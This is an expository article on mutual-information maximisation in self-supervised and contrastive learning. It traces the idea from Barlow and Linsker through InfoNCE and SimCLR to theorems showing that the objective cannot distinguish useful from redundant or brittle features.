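# Mutual-information maximisation in self-supervised learning, and why it permits redundant and brittle features

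## Mutual information, the InfoMax principle and contrastive learning

Self-supervised learning methods train neural networks on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data themselves. For example, a network might learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph. After training, engineers keep the *encoder*, the trained network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called the input's *representation*. A small model can then be trained on these representations to sort photographs by species, or recordings by speaker, with far fewer labels.

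Many of these methods use the InfoMax principle from information theory, which holds that the encoder should preserve as much information as possible, either about its input or about another version of the same input. Contrastive learning is its best-known form. The principle provides a numerical training target where there would otherwise be none. But the target depends only on the amount of information, not on what the information is about or how the vector arranges it, so an encoder can reach the highest possible score and still be of little use. Researchers noticed this well before the methods became popular.

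### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The unit of entropy is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

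$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after observing $Y$. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

A collection of pet photographs might be half cats and half dogs, with three quarters of the cats indoors and three quarters of the dogs outdoors. Before seeing a photograph, a viewer has one bit of uncertainty about the animal. If the viewer learns only that the background is indoors, the probability of a cat becomes 3/4, and the remaining entropy is 0.81 bits. An outdoor background leaves the same entropy, with a dog now the more likely animal. The mutual information between animal and background is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, or 0.13 nats. It would be one bit if every cat were indoors and every dog outdoors.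 Mutual information does not measure whether the animal or the background is worth knowing.

Many arguments in this field rely on the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. For example, blurring a photograph can destroy information about the animal in it, but no filter can add any. An encoder also processes its input, so at best it preserves the information already there.

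### From Barlow to Bell and Sejnowski

The idea of judging a perceptual system by the information it passes on came from neuroscience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays, where nerve cells pass signals on towards the brain, recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Suppose two nerve fibres can each carry one bit per time interval but always fire together. The pair has a capacity of two bits and carries at most one, so its redundancy is at least one half. A relay could send the same message down a single fibre without losing any information.

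In the late 1980s, Ralph Linsker, a researcher at IBM, proposed an information-based training rule for layered networks and named it "infomax". *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* considers one layer of cells feeding another. The rule is to choose, from a specified set of allowed mappings between the layers, the one that maximises the mutual information between input and output. The restriction to an allowed set is part of the principle, and Linsker kept it in a later restatement.

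The linear case shows why the restriction matters. Each output cell sums its inputs with adjustable weights, and random noise is then added. If the weights can grow without limit, the signal becomes arbitrarily large relative to the noise, and so the information rate also grows without limit. Linsker therefore fixed the sum of each cell's squared weights at one, though he called this constraint "quite arbitrary". Even then, the optimum was not unique. It determined how strongly the cells should respond to each spatial frequency but left the phases free, so weight patterns with quite different shapes carried exactly the same information. Linsker removed the ambiguity by making long connections noisier than short ones. The resulting cells had an excitatory centre and inhibitory flanks, a pattern also found in the retina.

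Maximising information can favour cells that repeat one another, because repeated measurements average noise away. When Linsker raised the noise on the connections in his models, neighbouring cells responded to increasingly overlapping regions of input.

Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, instead considered the case with no noise. A related conference paper, *A Non-Linear Information Maximization Algorithm That Performs Blind Separation*, derives that maximising mutual information in this case amounts to maximising the entropy of the output alone. With nonlinear units, the procedure pushed outputs towards statistical independence, which the abstract describes as "something akin to true redundancy reduction". The network separated the speakers in unknown mixtures of up to ten voices. The same principle led to overlapping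 cells in one model and independent ones in the other because the models made different assumptions about noise and about the units.

Between these two pieces of work came a plain warning. Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, a conference paper from 1991–92, trained a classifier without labels by maximising the mutual information between its inputs $x$ and the classes $c$ it assigned. If $y(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs, the objective splits into two terms:

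$$I(c;x) = H(\bar{y}) - \overline{H(y)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the average output, which is highest when the classes are equally common. The second is the average entropy of the individual outputs, which is lowest when the network assigns each input to a single class with certainty. Bridle and colleagues called the combination "firm but fair".

They then tried it on 30 points from a single round Gaussian cloud, which contains no classes. Given ten classes, the network divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. They concluded that any completely hard split into groups of similar size maximises the criterion, whether or not the groups are natural. For example, sorting a thousand distinct photographs by whether the file number is odd gives one bit of mutual information, the same as separating 500 cats from 500 dogs.

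*A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) gives a more recent example, in which a model with a free parameter for every data point and class is trained on a mixture of three Gaussians. Maximising mutual information produced balanced groups that matched none of the three Gaussians, because nothing tied a point's group to its position. Bridle and colleagues had observed that simple classifiers often give sensible groups anyway, since they lack the capacity to draw contorted boundaries. The sensible groups then result from the classifier's limited capacity rather than from the objective.

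### Two views instead of one

*A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) changed what a network's output should carry information about. Becker and Hinton trained two small networks on separate but related parts of the sensory input, such as neighbouring patches of a stereo image, to produce outputs that agree. Any agreement between the outputs must have a common cause in the world.

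Simply minimising the difference between the outputs fails, because both networks can settle on the same constant and ignore their inputs. Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain that the outputs should agree closely relative to how much they vary. For two single-number outputs $a$ and $b$ their measure was

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{V(a+b)}{V(a-b)},$$

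where $V$ is the variance over the training examples. If each output is the same Gaussian signal plus independent Gaussian noise, this equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs.

The stereo images were made of random dots, so only depth was consistent from one patch to the next, and the networks learned to extract it. A larger version learned to predict the depth of a patch from four neighbours, with weights of −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The ideal weights for the surfaces shown are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167. Becker and Hinton also pointed out that their method, unlike Linsker's, ignores any information in the input that is not coherent across space.

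Modern papers call the two parts *views*. A view is one version of an example: a crop, a recolouring, one half of an image, or its caption. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. The original InfoMax objective, for an encoder $g$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{G}$, is

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} I(X; g(X)),$$

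and the multi-view objective, for views $X_1$ and $X_2$ of the same example, is

$$\max_{g_1,g_2} I(g_1(X_1); g_2(X_2)).$$

The mutual information between two representations of the same input, $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, is a lower bound on $I(X;(Z_1,Z_2))$, the original InfoMax objective for an encoder that outputs both vectors together. Because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both come from the input $X$ and have no other connection, the data-processing inequality gives $I(Z_1;Z_2) \le I(X;Z_1)$. Including $Z_2$ alongside $Z_1$ cannot reduce the information about $X$, so $I(X;Z_1) \le I(X;(Z_1,Z_2))$.

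A high multi-view score therefore guarantees that the representation contains at least that much information about the input. An encoder can drop details that only one view contains without lowering the score, so the designer's choice of views determines what the encoder has to keep.

The switch also makes mutual information easier to estimate, because representations have far fewer dimensions than images. Mutual information is hard to estimate between variables with many dimensions, and according to *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024), the high dimension of the data is the obstacle to the direct approach.

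### InfoNCE

The multi-view form became popular in 2018. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained encoders on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments by predicting later parts of a signal from earlier parts. They predicted the representation of the later part because predicting raw sound or pixels uses most of a model's capacity on detail. They noted that an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains ten. A month later Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, introduced Deep InfoMax, which maximises mutual information between an image and the encoder's output. They found that the representations worked much better for later tasks when the objective took account of locality in the image,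 and they added a second term that pulls the representations towards a chosen distribution.

The loss that van den Oord and colleagues introduced, *InfoNCE*, is now the standard one in contrastive learning. It turns the estimation of mutual information into a matching game. Take $K$ examples and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the representations of the two views of example $i$. Given $u_i$, the model has to pick out its true partner $v_i$ from the $K$ candidates $v_1,\dots,v_K$. A function $f$, the *critic*, scores how well any two representations match. The scores determine the probability $p_i$ that the model assigns to the true partner:

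$$p_i = \frac{\exp f(u_i,v_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp f(u_i,v_j)},$$

where the sum runs over all $K$ candidates. The estimate of mutual information is $\log K$ plus the average logarithm of this probability:

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \log K + \mathbb{E}[\log p_i] \le I(U;V).$$

The InfoNCE loss is $\log K$ minus this estimate, so lowering the loss raises the estimate. The inequality holds for every critic if the examples are drawn independently.

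Suppose $K=4$ and the critic gives the true partner a score of 3 and each of the others a score of 0. The model then assigns the true partner a probability of $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 0.87. The loss is $-\ln 0.87 = 0.14$ nats, and the estimate is $\ln 4 - 0.14 = 1.25$ nats. A critic that gave all four candidates the same score would yield an estimate of zero, and perfect matching would yield $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats. The estimate cannot exceed $\log K$, however much information the views share.

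Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible critic reflects the ratio of a candidate's probability given $u_i$ to its overall probability. In practice, critics are usually simple. Tschannen and colleagues list three common designs: a bilinear form $u^\top W v$, an inner product taken after each vector passes through its own small network, and a single network that receives both vectors at once.

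A practitioner therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between two representations. That mutual information is itself a lower bound on the information about the input, and either bound can be loose.

### One training step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google developed SimCLR, the clearest example of the procedure, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Two views of the same image form a *positive pair*, and views of two different images form a *negative pair*. With the default settings, a training step runs as follows.

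1. Draw a batch of $N = 4{,}096$ images.
2. Make two views of each image by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it. This gives 8,192 views.
3. Pass every view through the encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-50, to get a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers.
4. Pass each $h$ through a small extra network, the *projection head*, to get a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
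5. For every pair of views, compute the cosine similarity of their $z$ vectors and divide it by a constant $\tau$, the temperature.
6. For each view $i$ with partner $j$, compute the loss
$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$
The sum runs over the partner and the 8,190 views of other images in the batch.
7. Average the losses and adjust the weights of both networks so that the average falls.

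Training draws positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart. Afterwards, the projection head is discarded and the encoder's output $h$ serves as the representation.

In information-theoretic terms, the scaled cosine similarity is the critic. The projection head can count as either the last layers of the encoder or part of the critic, and Tschannen and colleagues remark that the distinction is blurry. Either way, the bound holds for $h$ by the data-processing inequality, because $z$ is a function of $h$ and cannot carry more information than $h$.

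Negative pairs are one way to stop the encoder from giving every input the same vector. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) reviews *non-contrastive* methods, which have no negative pairs and prevent this collapse through the network's design or an extra penalty.

SimCLR was still a common starting point in late 2025. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses it as the main example because many later algorithms refer back to it. Contrastive objectives are also used in deep clustering, which groups unlabelled data with neural networks. Ohl and colleagues call mutual information a historical cornerstone of that field.

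### Linear evaluation

A low training loss is weak evidence that a representation is good, so researchers test representations separately. In *linear evaluation*, they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations with labelled data, and report the classifier's accuracy on test examples. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the coordinates, so a high score is mostly due to the encoder. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SimCLR's best representation reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels.

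Linear evaluation measures how easily a simple model can extract information from a representation, not how much information the representation contains. In speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier on the learned representations identified which of 41 speech sounds was present 64.6% of the time. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy on the same representations to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained end to end on the labels, which shows that some of the information was in a form that a linear model could not use.

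The score also depends on the task and on the views. The same representations identified which of 251 people was speaking with 97.4% accuracy, against 98.5% for the fully supervised network, a much smaller gap than for speech sounds. The figure of 64.6% came from an encoder that predicted 12 steps ahead, with each step being ten milliseconds of audio. An encoder that followed the same principle and used the same loss, but predicted only two steps ahead, reached 28.5%.

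### "Redundant" and "brittle"

Critics of these methods often call the features redundant, a word with three easily confused meanings in this literature.

*Nuisance information*, which many papers call "redundant information", is information in a representation that is irrelevant to the later task. Whether information is a nuisance depends on that task. The tint a camera gives its photographs is irrelevant to identifying dog breeds, but it helps to identify which camera took them. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun define a representation $T$ of an input $X$ as *sufficient* for a target $Y$ if $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$, meaning that $T$ has lost no information about the target. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation, so that it keeps as little other information as possible. An encoder that copies its input produces a representation that is sufficient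 for every target but minimal for very few.

*Duplicated coordinates* repeat information that other coordinates of the representation already provide, as when 50 of 128 numbers all rise and fall with the brightness of the image. This sense of redundancy is the closest to Barlow's, and it is the one behind the name of a later method, Barlow Twins. Duplication need not involve nuisance information, since a representation can also repeat useful information.

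*Shared information* is information present in both views. Information theorists also call this "redundancy", which is not a criticism here because the multi-view objective is designed to capture shared information. Some shared information can still be a nuisance. For example, two crops of a photograph of a dog share the camera's tint as well as the dog.

A representation is *brittle* if its usefulness drops sharply when the data or the task changes. This can happen when a network learns a *shortcut*, an easy feature that solves the training task but does not help with later tasks. Chen and colleagues suspected that their own system was using colour as a shortcut. Random crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colours, and they found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart, so a network could match crops to photographs by learning only colour statistics.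 When they applied one image transformation at a time, the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly, but its representations were still poor. Combining random crops with colour distortion made the matching task harder and the representations much better.

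## Proofs about the exact objective: what mutual information cannot tell apart

Bad estimates of mutual information cause some of the problems with InfoMax methods. The problems below would remain even if we could compute mutual information exactly and always find the encoder that maximises it, because they follow from the definition of mutual information.

One example serves for the whole argument. A dataset contains pairs of photographs of animals, one taken from the front and one from the side. These are the two views, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Three independent variables differ from pair to pair, and every value of each is equally likely:

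- the animal's class, one of 10 species ($\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits);
- the colour tint of both photographs, one of 16 (4 bits);
- the watermark stamped on both photographs, one of 256 patterns (8 bits).

Together the three variables have 40,960 combinations, or 15.32 bits. For now the photographs contain nothing else, and each one shows all three clearly, so $I(X_1;X_2) = 15.32$ bits. The later task, naming the species, takes 3.32 bits, and the other 12 are nuisance information.

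### Invertible maps leave the score unchanged

A map is invertible if one can always recover its input from its output. Let $f$ be such a map. Since $f(X_1)$ depends on $X_2$ only through $X_1$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(f(X_1);X_2) \le I(X_1;X_2).$$

But $X_1$ is also a function of $f(X_1)$, namely $f^{-1}(f(X_1))$, so the same inequality holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. The same argument applies to $X_2$, so an invertible encoder on either side, or on both, leaves the mutual information unchanged.

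For discrete variables, mutual information is a sum of terms that contain only probabilities. The values $x$ and $y$ serve as labels, so renaming them changes none of the terms.

Four different encoders for the animal photographs all score 15.32 bits. The first outputs the raw pixels. The second outputs a losslessly compressed file, such as a PNG. The third outputs a well-organised code with ten on-off coordinates for the species, 16 for the tint and 256 for the watermark. The fourth numbers the 40,960 combinations in random order and outputs each photograph's number.

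They would score very differently in linear evaluation. A linear classifier can identify the species from the organised code without error. With the random number, it can only cut the number line into ten intervals, one for each species. Any long interval contains all ten species in nearly equal proportions, so accuracy stays close to the 10% expected by chance. Tschannen and colleagues make the same point with the compressed file. A linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels, although compression loses no information. They also trained invertible networks to confirm that equally informative representations can differ widely in accuracy.

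The same thing happens with graphs as well as images. A graph is a network of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning*, Suresh, Li and colleagues (2021) found that an encoder that gave every graph its own representation, and so kept the mutual information at its maximum, became much worse at predicting the true labels when they also trained it to fit random ones.

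Invariance also means that the exact objective cannot favour a *disentangled* representation, in which separate parts correspond to separate causes of variation in the data. It gives the organised code, which is disentangled, the same score as the random number, which is as entangled as a code can be. Any preference for the organised code has to come from something other than mutual information, such as the design of the encoder or the critic.

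With continuous data, Tschannen and colleagues point out, the original InfoMax objective $I(X;g(X))$ can be infinite for an invertible encoder $g$, in which case every such encoder has the same infinite score. The multi-view version is finite when neither view determines the other. For instance, the top half of a handwritten digit does not determine every pixel of the bottom half. But the score is still the same for every invertible encoder.

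### Duplicated coordinates cost nothing

Let $Z$ be any representation of an input $X$, and let $[Z,Z]$ be the longer vector that lists it twice. One can recover $Z$ from $[Z,Z]$ by deleting half of it, so the map from one to the other is invertible on the vectors that actually occur. It follows that

$$I(X;[Z,Z]) = I(X;Z).$$

The chain rule for mutual information gives the same result. The information in the pair is the information in the first copy plus whatever the second adds once the first is known, and the second adds nothing:

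$$I(X;[Z,Z]) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Z\mid Z) = I(X;Z) + 0.$$

Exact copies therefore neither raise nor lower the score. Linsker's overlapping cells were not exact copies, because each carried its own noise.

A copy can still take up room that the encoder needs for something else. If an encoder has two coordinates that can each take 256 values, writing the watermark in both gives 8 bits of mutual information. Writing the watermark in one and the 160 combinations of class and tint in the other gives the full 15.32 bits. The objective works against duplication here only because each coordinate can take so few values. A single real number can encode all 40,960 combinations of watermark, class and tint, so an encoder that outputs 128 real numbers can repeat the same one 128 times and still reach the maximum. A linear classifier can then do no better with all 128 coordinates than with one.

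### What a limited encoder keeps

Practical encoders have finite capacity, and one might hope that this limit forces them to concentrate on what matters. If an encoder can produce only 256 different outputs, the entropy of its output is at most 8 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so the highest possible score is 8 bits.

An encoder that keeps only the watermark reaches that maximum. Its output is independent of the species, so a classifier trained on it can only guess. An encoder that keeps the species and tint uses 160 of its 256 outputs and scores 7.32 bits. The useless representation therefore scores higher than one from which the species can be read without error. The encoder cannot keep both the species and the watermark, because that would take 2,560 outputs.

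The ranking depends only on how many values each variable has. If the photographer used 64 watermarks instead of 256, the watermark alone would carry 6 bits, and class plus tint would rank higher, even though the animals and the task would be the same.

Any encoder that divides the 40,960 combinations evenly among its 256 outputs, with 160 for each, reaches 8 bits, just as encoding the watermark does. One such division gives each species 25 outputs of its own and uses the remaining six for the leftover combinations. Its output identifies the species with certainty in 250 of 256 cases, or 97.7% of the time. The objective therefore gives the same top score to an encoder whose output almost always identifies the species and to one whose output carries no information about it, so something other than the objective has to determine which is learned.

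Without the limit, the encoder has to keep all 15.32 bits to reach the maximum, which include the species and the 12 bits of tint and watermark. Suresh and colleagues similarly warn that irrelevant information can be enough to tell every graph from every other, so an encoder can satisfy InfoMax with it and end up with a brittle representation. The encoder that keeps only the watermark is an extreme case, because its output is useless on photographs without watermarks.

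### The multi-view assumption

The best theoretical case for the multi-view objective starts from an assumption about the data. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, stated it in terms of conditional mutual information. For a task with target $Y$, the quantity $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$ is the average amount that $X_2$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $X_1$. The *multi-view assumption* is that this is small in both directions:

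$$I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;X_1\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, both views contain what matters to the task. Sridharan and Kakade's examples include photographs of an object from different angles, and a document paired with its translation. Neither view has to predict the target well. $\varepsilon$ can be zero even if both are poor evidence in the same way, so the assumption suits noisy data. It is also weaker than the condition in an earlier theory of learning from two views, which required the views to be independent once the target is known. Two photographs with the same watermark violate that condition, but they satisfy the multi-view assumption when the task is to name the species.

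The guarantees concern representations that lose nothing the views share. Here the second view takes the place of the target in the definition of sufficiency: a representation $Z_1$ of $X_1$ is sufficient if $I(Z_1;X_2)=I(X_1;X_2)$, and minimal sufficient if it also keeps as little else about $X_1$ as possible. An encoder pair that reaches the maximum of the multi-view objective produces sufficient representations, provided that the encoders are flexible enough to attain the upper limit in

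$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\le I(X_1;Z_2)\le I(X_1;X_2).$$

In the animal example, the triple of class, tint and watermark is minimal sufficient. The watermark alone is not sufficient because it contains only 8 of the 15.32 shared bits, so the guarantees do not cover the encoder with 256 outputs.

### What the assumption guarantees

Sridharan and Kakade show that a sufficient representation $Z$ of the first view satisfies

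$$I(Z;Y)\ge I(X_1;Y)-\varepsilon.$$

The proof takes only a few steps. The information about $Y$ that $Z$ has lost is $I(X_1;Y\mid Z)$. This cannot exceed what $X_1$ reveals about $Y$ and $X_2$ together, given $Z$, and the chain rule splits that larger quantity in two:

$$I(X_1;Y\mid Z)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid Z)+I(X_1;Y\mid X_2,Z).$$

The first term on the right is zero because a sufficient $Z$ contains all the information $X_1$ has about $X_2$. The second is at most $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$ because $Z$ is a function of $X_1$, and $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ by assumption.

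They also show that, for any loss between 0 and 1, the best predictor that uses only $Z$ does at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ worse than the best predictor that uses both views. Because of the square root, this guarantee is weaker than a small $\varepsilon$ suggests. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ nats, the bound permits an error rate ten percentage points higher.

The "best possible predictor" can be arbitrarily complex. The random numbering of the 40,960 combinations satisfies both bounds with $\varepsilon=0$, since a lookup table could turn each number into the right species. The guarantee covers how much information survives but, because of invariance, not how easily a linear classifier can use it. Sridharan and Kakade warned that learning from such an abstract code needs care, and that it was unclear how to find one without knowing the distribution of the data. They obtained a more practical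 result for canonical correlation analysis, a classical linear method that finds directions in which two views are correlated. Under the multi-view assumption and some conditions on the loss, keeping only the strongly correlated directions loses little predictive accuracy.

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, do prove something about linear predictors. They measure the assumption by prediction error instead of information. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the average squared difference between the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone and the best prediction from both views, and let $\varepsilon_2$ be the same for $X_2$. Consider a roundabout strategy: infer the second view from the first, then predict the target from the inferred second view. Its average squared distance from the best prediction is at most

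$$\varepsilon_1+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}+\varepsilon_2.$$

If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 0.04. The two ways of stating the assumption are connected because, when the target is between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon_1$ is at most half of $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$.

Contrastive training supplies what this strategy needs, because a perfectly trained critic reveals the ratio

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)},$$

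which is how much more often the two views occur together than they would by chance. Tosh and colleagues draw $m$ second views at random, call them landmarks, and represent $x_1$ by its ratio to each of them. They prove that some linear function of this vector comes within the bound above, plus terms that vanish as $m$ grows.

This does not contradict the invariance result. The theorem covers one particular representation, built from the ratio, and an invertible scrambling of that vector would have the same mutual information without the guarantee. Tosh and colleagues likewise describe the connection with mutual information as secondary to the agreement between the views about the target.

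Their guarantee requires many more landmarks when the views share nuisance information. In the animal example, the ratio is 40,960 if the landmark has the same species, tint and watermark as the photograph, and zero otherwise. A photograph whose combination is missing from the landmarks gets a vector of zeros, which gives a classifier no information about it. The theorem requires a number of landmarks proportional to a variance. For a task that separates five of the species from the other five, this variance is 40,960, but it would be 10 if the views shared only the species. Sharing the tint and watermark therefore raises the required number of landmarks 4,096-fold, even though each view fully determines the species.

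In practice, engineers train vectors directly instead of using landmarks. Tosh and colleagues show that an exact solution then exists if the vectors have one coordinate for each value of a hidden variable that accounts for all the dependence between the views. That is 40,960 coordinates in this example, compared with 2,048 in SimCLR's representation. Approximate solutions exist with fewer coordinates, but the proof does not establish that training would find a useful one at any given size. Small training errors may also matter a great deal, because the bound multiplies any shortfall in the loss by $(1+g_{\max})^4$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of the ratio. This factor is about $2.8\times10^{18}$ in the example.

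Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, make the nuisance explicit. They assume that $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$ and prove, as Sridharan and Kakade had, that a sufficient representation loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the information about the task. A second theorem concerns everything else in the representation. Even the minimal sufficient representation contains

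$$I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$$

of information about the input that has no bearing on the target. This is what the views still have in common once the target is known. For the animals it is the 12 bits of tint and watermark, and no encoder can discard them without lowering its score.

The bound on classification error is weak because it allows an error rate of 50% even when a supervised model would make no errors and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The information inequality is more useful in that case, since it implies that the representation determines the class, so the error is zero.

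Tsai and colleagues also built a setting in which the assumption holds exactly and the views share little else. They paired images of the same handwritten character drawn by different people, then shifted or rotated one of them. Drawing style differs between the two images, so it is not shared information. But pairing the images requires knowing which character each one shows, which is also the label in the later task. With unlabelled data, the designer has to rely on crops and recolourings.

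A guarantee based on a common cause has the same problem. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the multi-view assumption as a diagram in which a hidden variable $S$ produces both views and accounts for everything they have in common. Under that assumption, $I(Z_1;Z_2)\le I(X_1;S)$, so a high score ensures that the first view is informative about $S$. The paper treats $S$ as the meaning of the image, but if both photographs have the same watermark, $S$ has to include it, because otherwise the views would still be dependent given $S$. The species then makes up 3.32 of the 15.32 bits in $S$.

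### When only one view has the information

Whether the assumption holds depends on the task as well as the views. Tsai and colleagues consider it mild for image augmentation, arguing that cropping or recolouring changes an image's style but not its content, and that tasks depend on content. They acknowledge that it fails when the alteration is drastic, such as when added noise covers the object. It can also fail under milder alterations for some tasks. For example, randomly recolouring the second view removes the tint from the information the views share, and identifying the camera may depend on that tint.

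Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, work out what happens then. They give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which share enough to identify a person but not enough to track an object across the screen. Their main theorem states that for a minimal sufficient representation $Z_{\min}$ of the first view,

$$I(X_1;Y)=I(Z_{\min};Y)+I(X_1;Y\mid X_2).$$

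The last term is the task information found only in the first view. The minimal representation loses all of it, while a sufficient representation that is not minimal may keep some or all of it.

In the example, suppose each animal also wears a tag with one of four shapes, equally likely and independent of everything else, and that only the front photograph shows the tag. The tag adds two bits to $X_1$ and nothing to $I(X_1;X_2)$. If the task is to identify the shape, the minimal representation contains no information about it, so the best classifier is wrong 75% of the time. An encoder that keeps the tag along with the shared variables has the same score and allows a classifier to make no errors.

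Wang and colleagues also compare error rates in general. For classification, they show that the minimal representation has a higher *upper bound* on error, which does not by itself prove that its error is higher. For regression, they derive an exact expression for the error, under assumptions about the shape of the prediction errors. They state at the outset that they assume throughout that the representation holds its information in the most suitable form.

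The theorem is about minimal representations, but maximising mutual information does not require an encoder to be minimal. Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive encoders end up close to minimal anyway, because the only training signal for one view comes from the other. This argument is informal, so it needs experimental evidence.

They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then added a term that rewards the encoder for retaining enough information to reconstruct its input. Linear-evaluation accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 85.76% to 85.78%, but it rose on other datasets, from 42.81% to 54.16% for flower species, from 29.52% to 33.67% for textures and from 92.41% to 95.84% for traffic signs. Without the extra term, average accuracy on the other datasets fell as training continued, as one would expect if the encoder were gradually discarding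 information that the views do not share.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite, using penalties meant to remove view-specific information, including one from *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020). The penalties made little difference to accuracy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that there was little left to remove. But the penalties may also have removed little of what was there. There is no measurement to show which explanation is right, because Wang and colleagues considered mutual information too difficult to measure in these experiments and assumed that a larger weight on the extra term meant more information retained.

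Other results suggest a more general cause than the use of two views. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the gain on flowers was only about one point, from 93.52% to 94.53%. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels, a similar extra term raised its accuracy on flowers from 46.14% to 53.15%. A network trained to predict a particular target, whether a label or another view, may lose information that the prediction doesn't require. When they gave the extra term too much weight, accuracy fell again, which they attribute to noise that came in with the useful information.

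### Information for choosing actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The agent first has to represent the state of its surroundings, and researchers have proposed several information objectives for learning that representation. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which of these objectives guarantee that the agent can still learn the best behaviour. They call a representation sufficient if it never merges two states in which some action has different long-term values, and an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it is sufficient.

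Let $Z_t$ be the representation of the state at time $t$, and $A_t$ the action taken then. They analysed three objectives:

| Objective | What it measures | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)$ | how well the present state and action predict the next state | yes |
| $I(Z_{t+k};Z_t)$ | how well the present state alone predicts a later state | no |
| $I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$ | how well two states reveal the action taken between them | no |

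The second objective is the closest to contrastive learning, with the present and the future as the two views. Rakelly and colleagues show that it is not sufficient, using a world of four states and two actions in which the data come from an agent that picks actions at random. Two of the states lead to the same pair of successors with equal probability, so they are interchangeable for predicting the future, and an encoder can merge them without lowering its score. But the action that leads to the reward in one of them is the wrong action in the other. An agent that cannot tell them apart earns 0.5, while the best behaviour earns 1.0.

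The third objective instead fails because an encoder can maximise it by representing only what the agent controls, although the reward may depend on other things. In a second small example, this again halves the return. Also requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward does not fix the problem, because the states that the encoder merges can have the same immediate reward.

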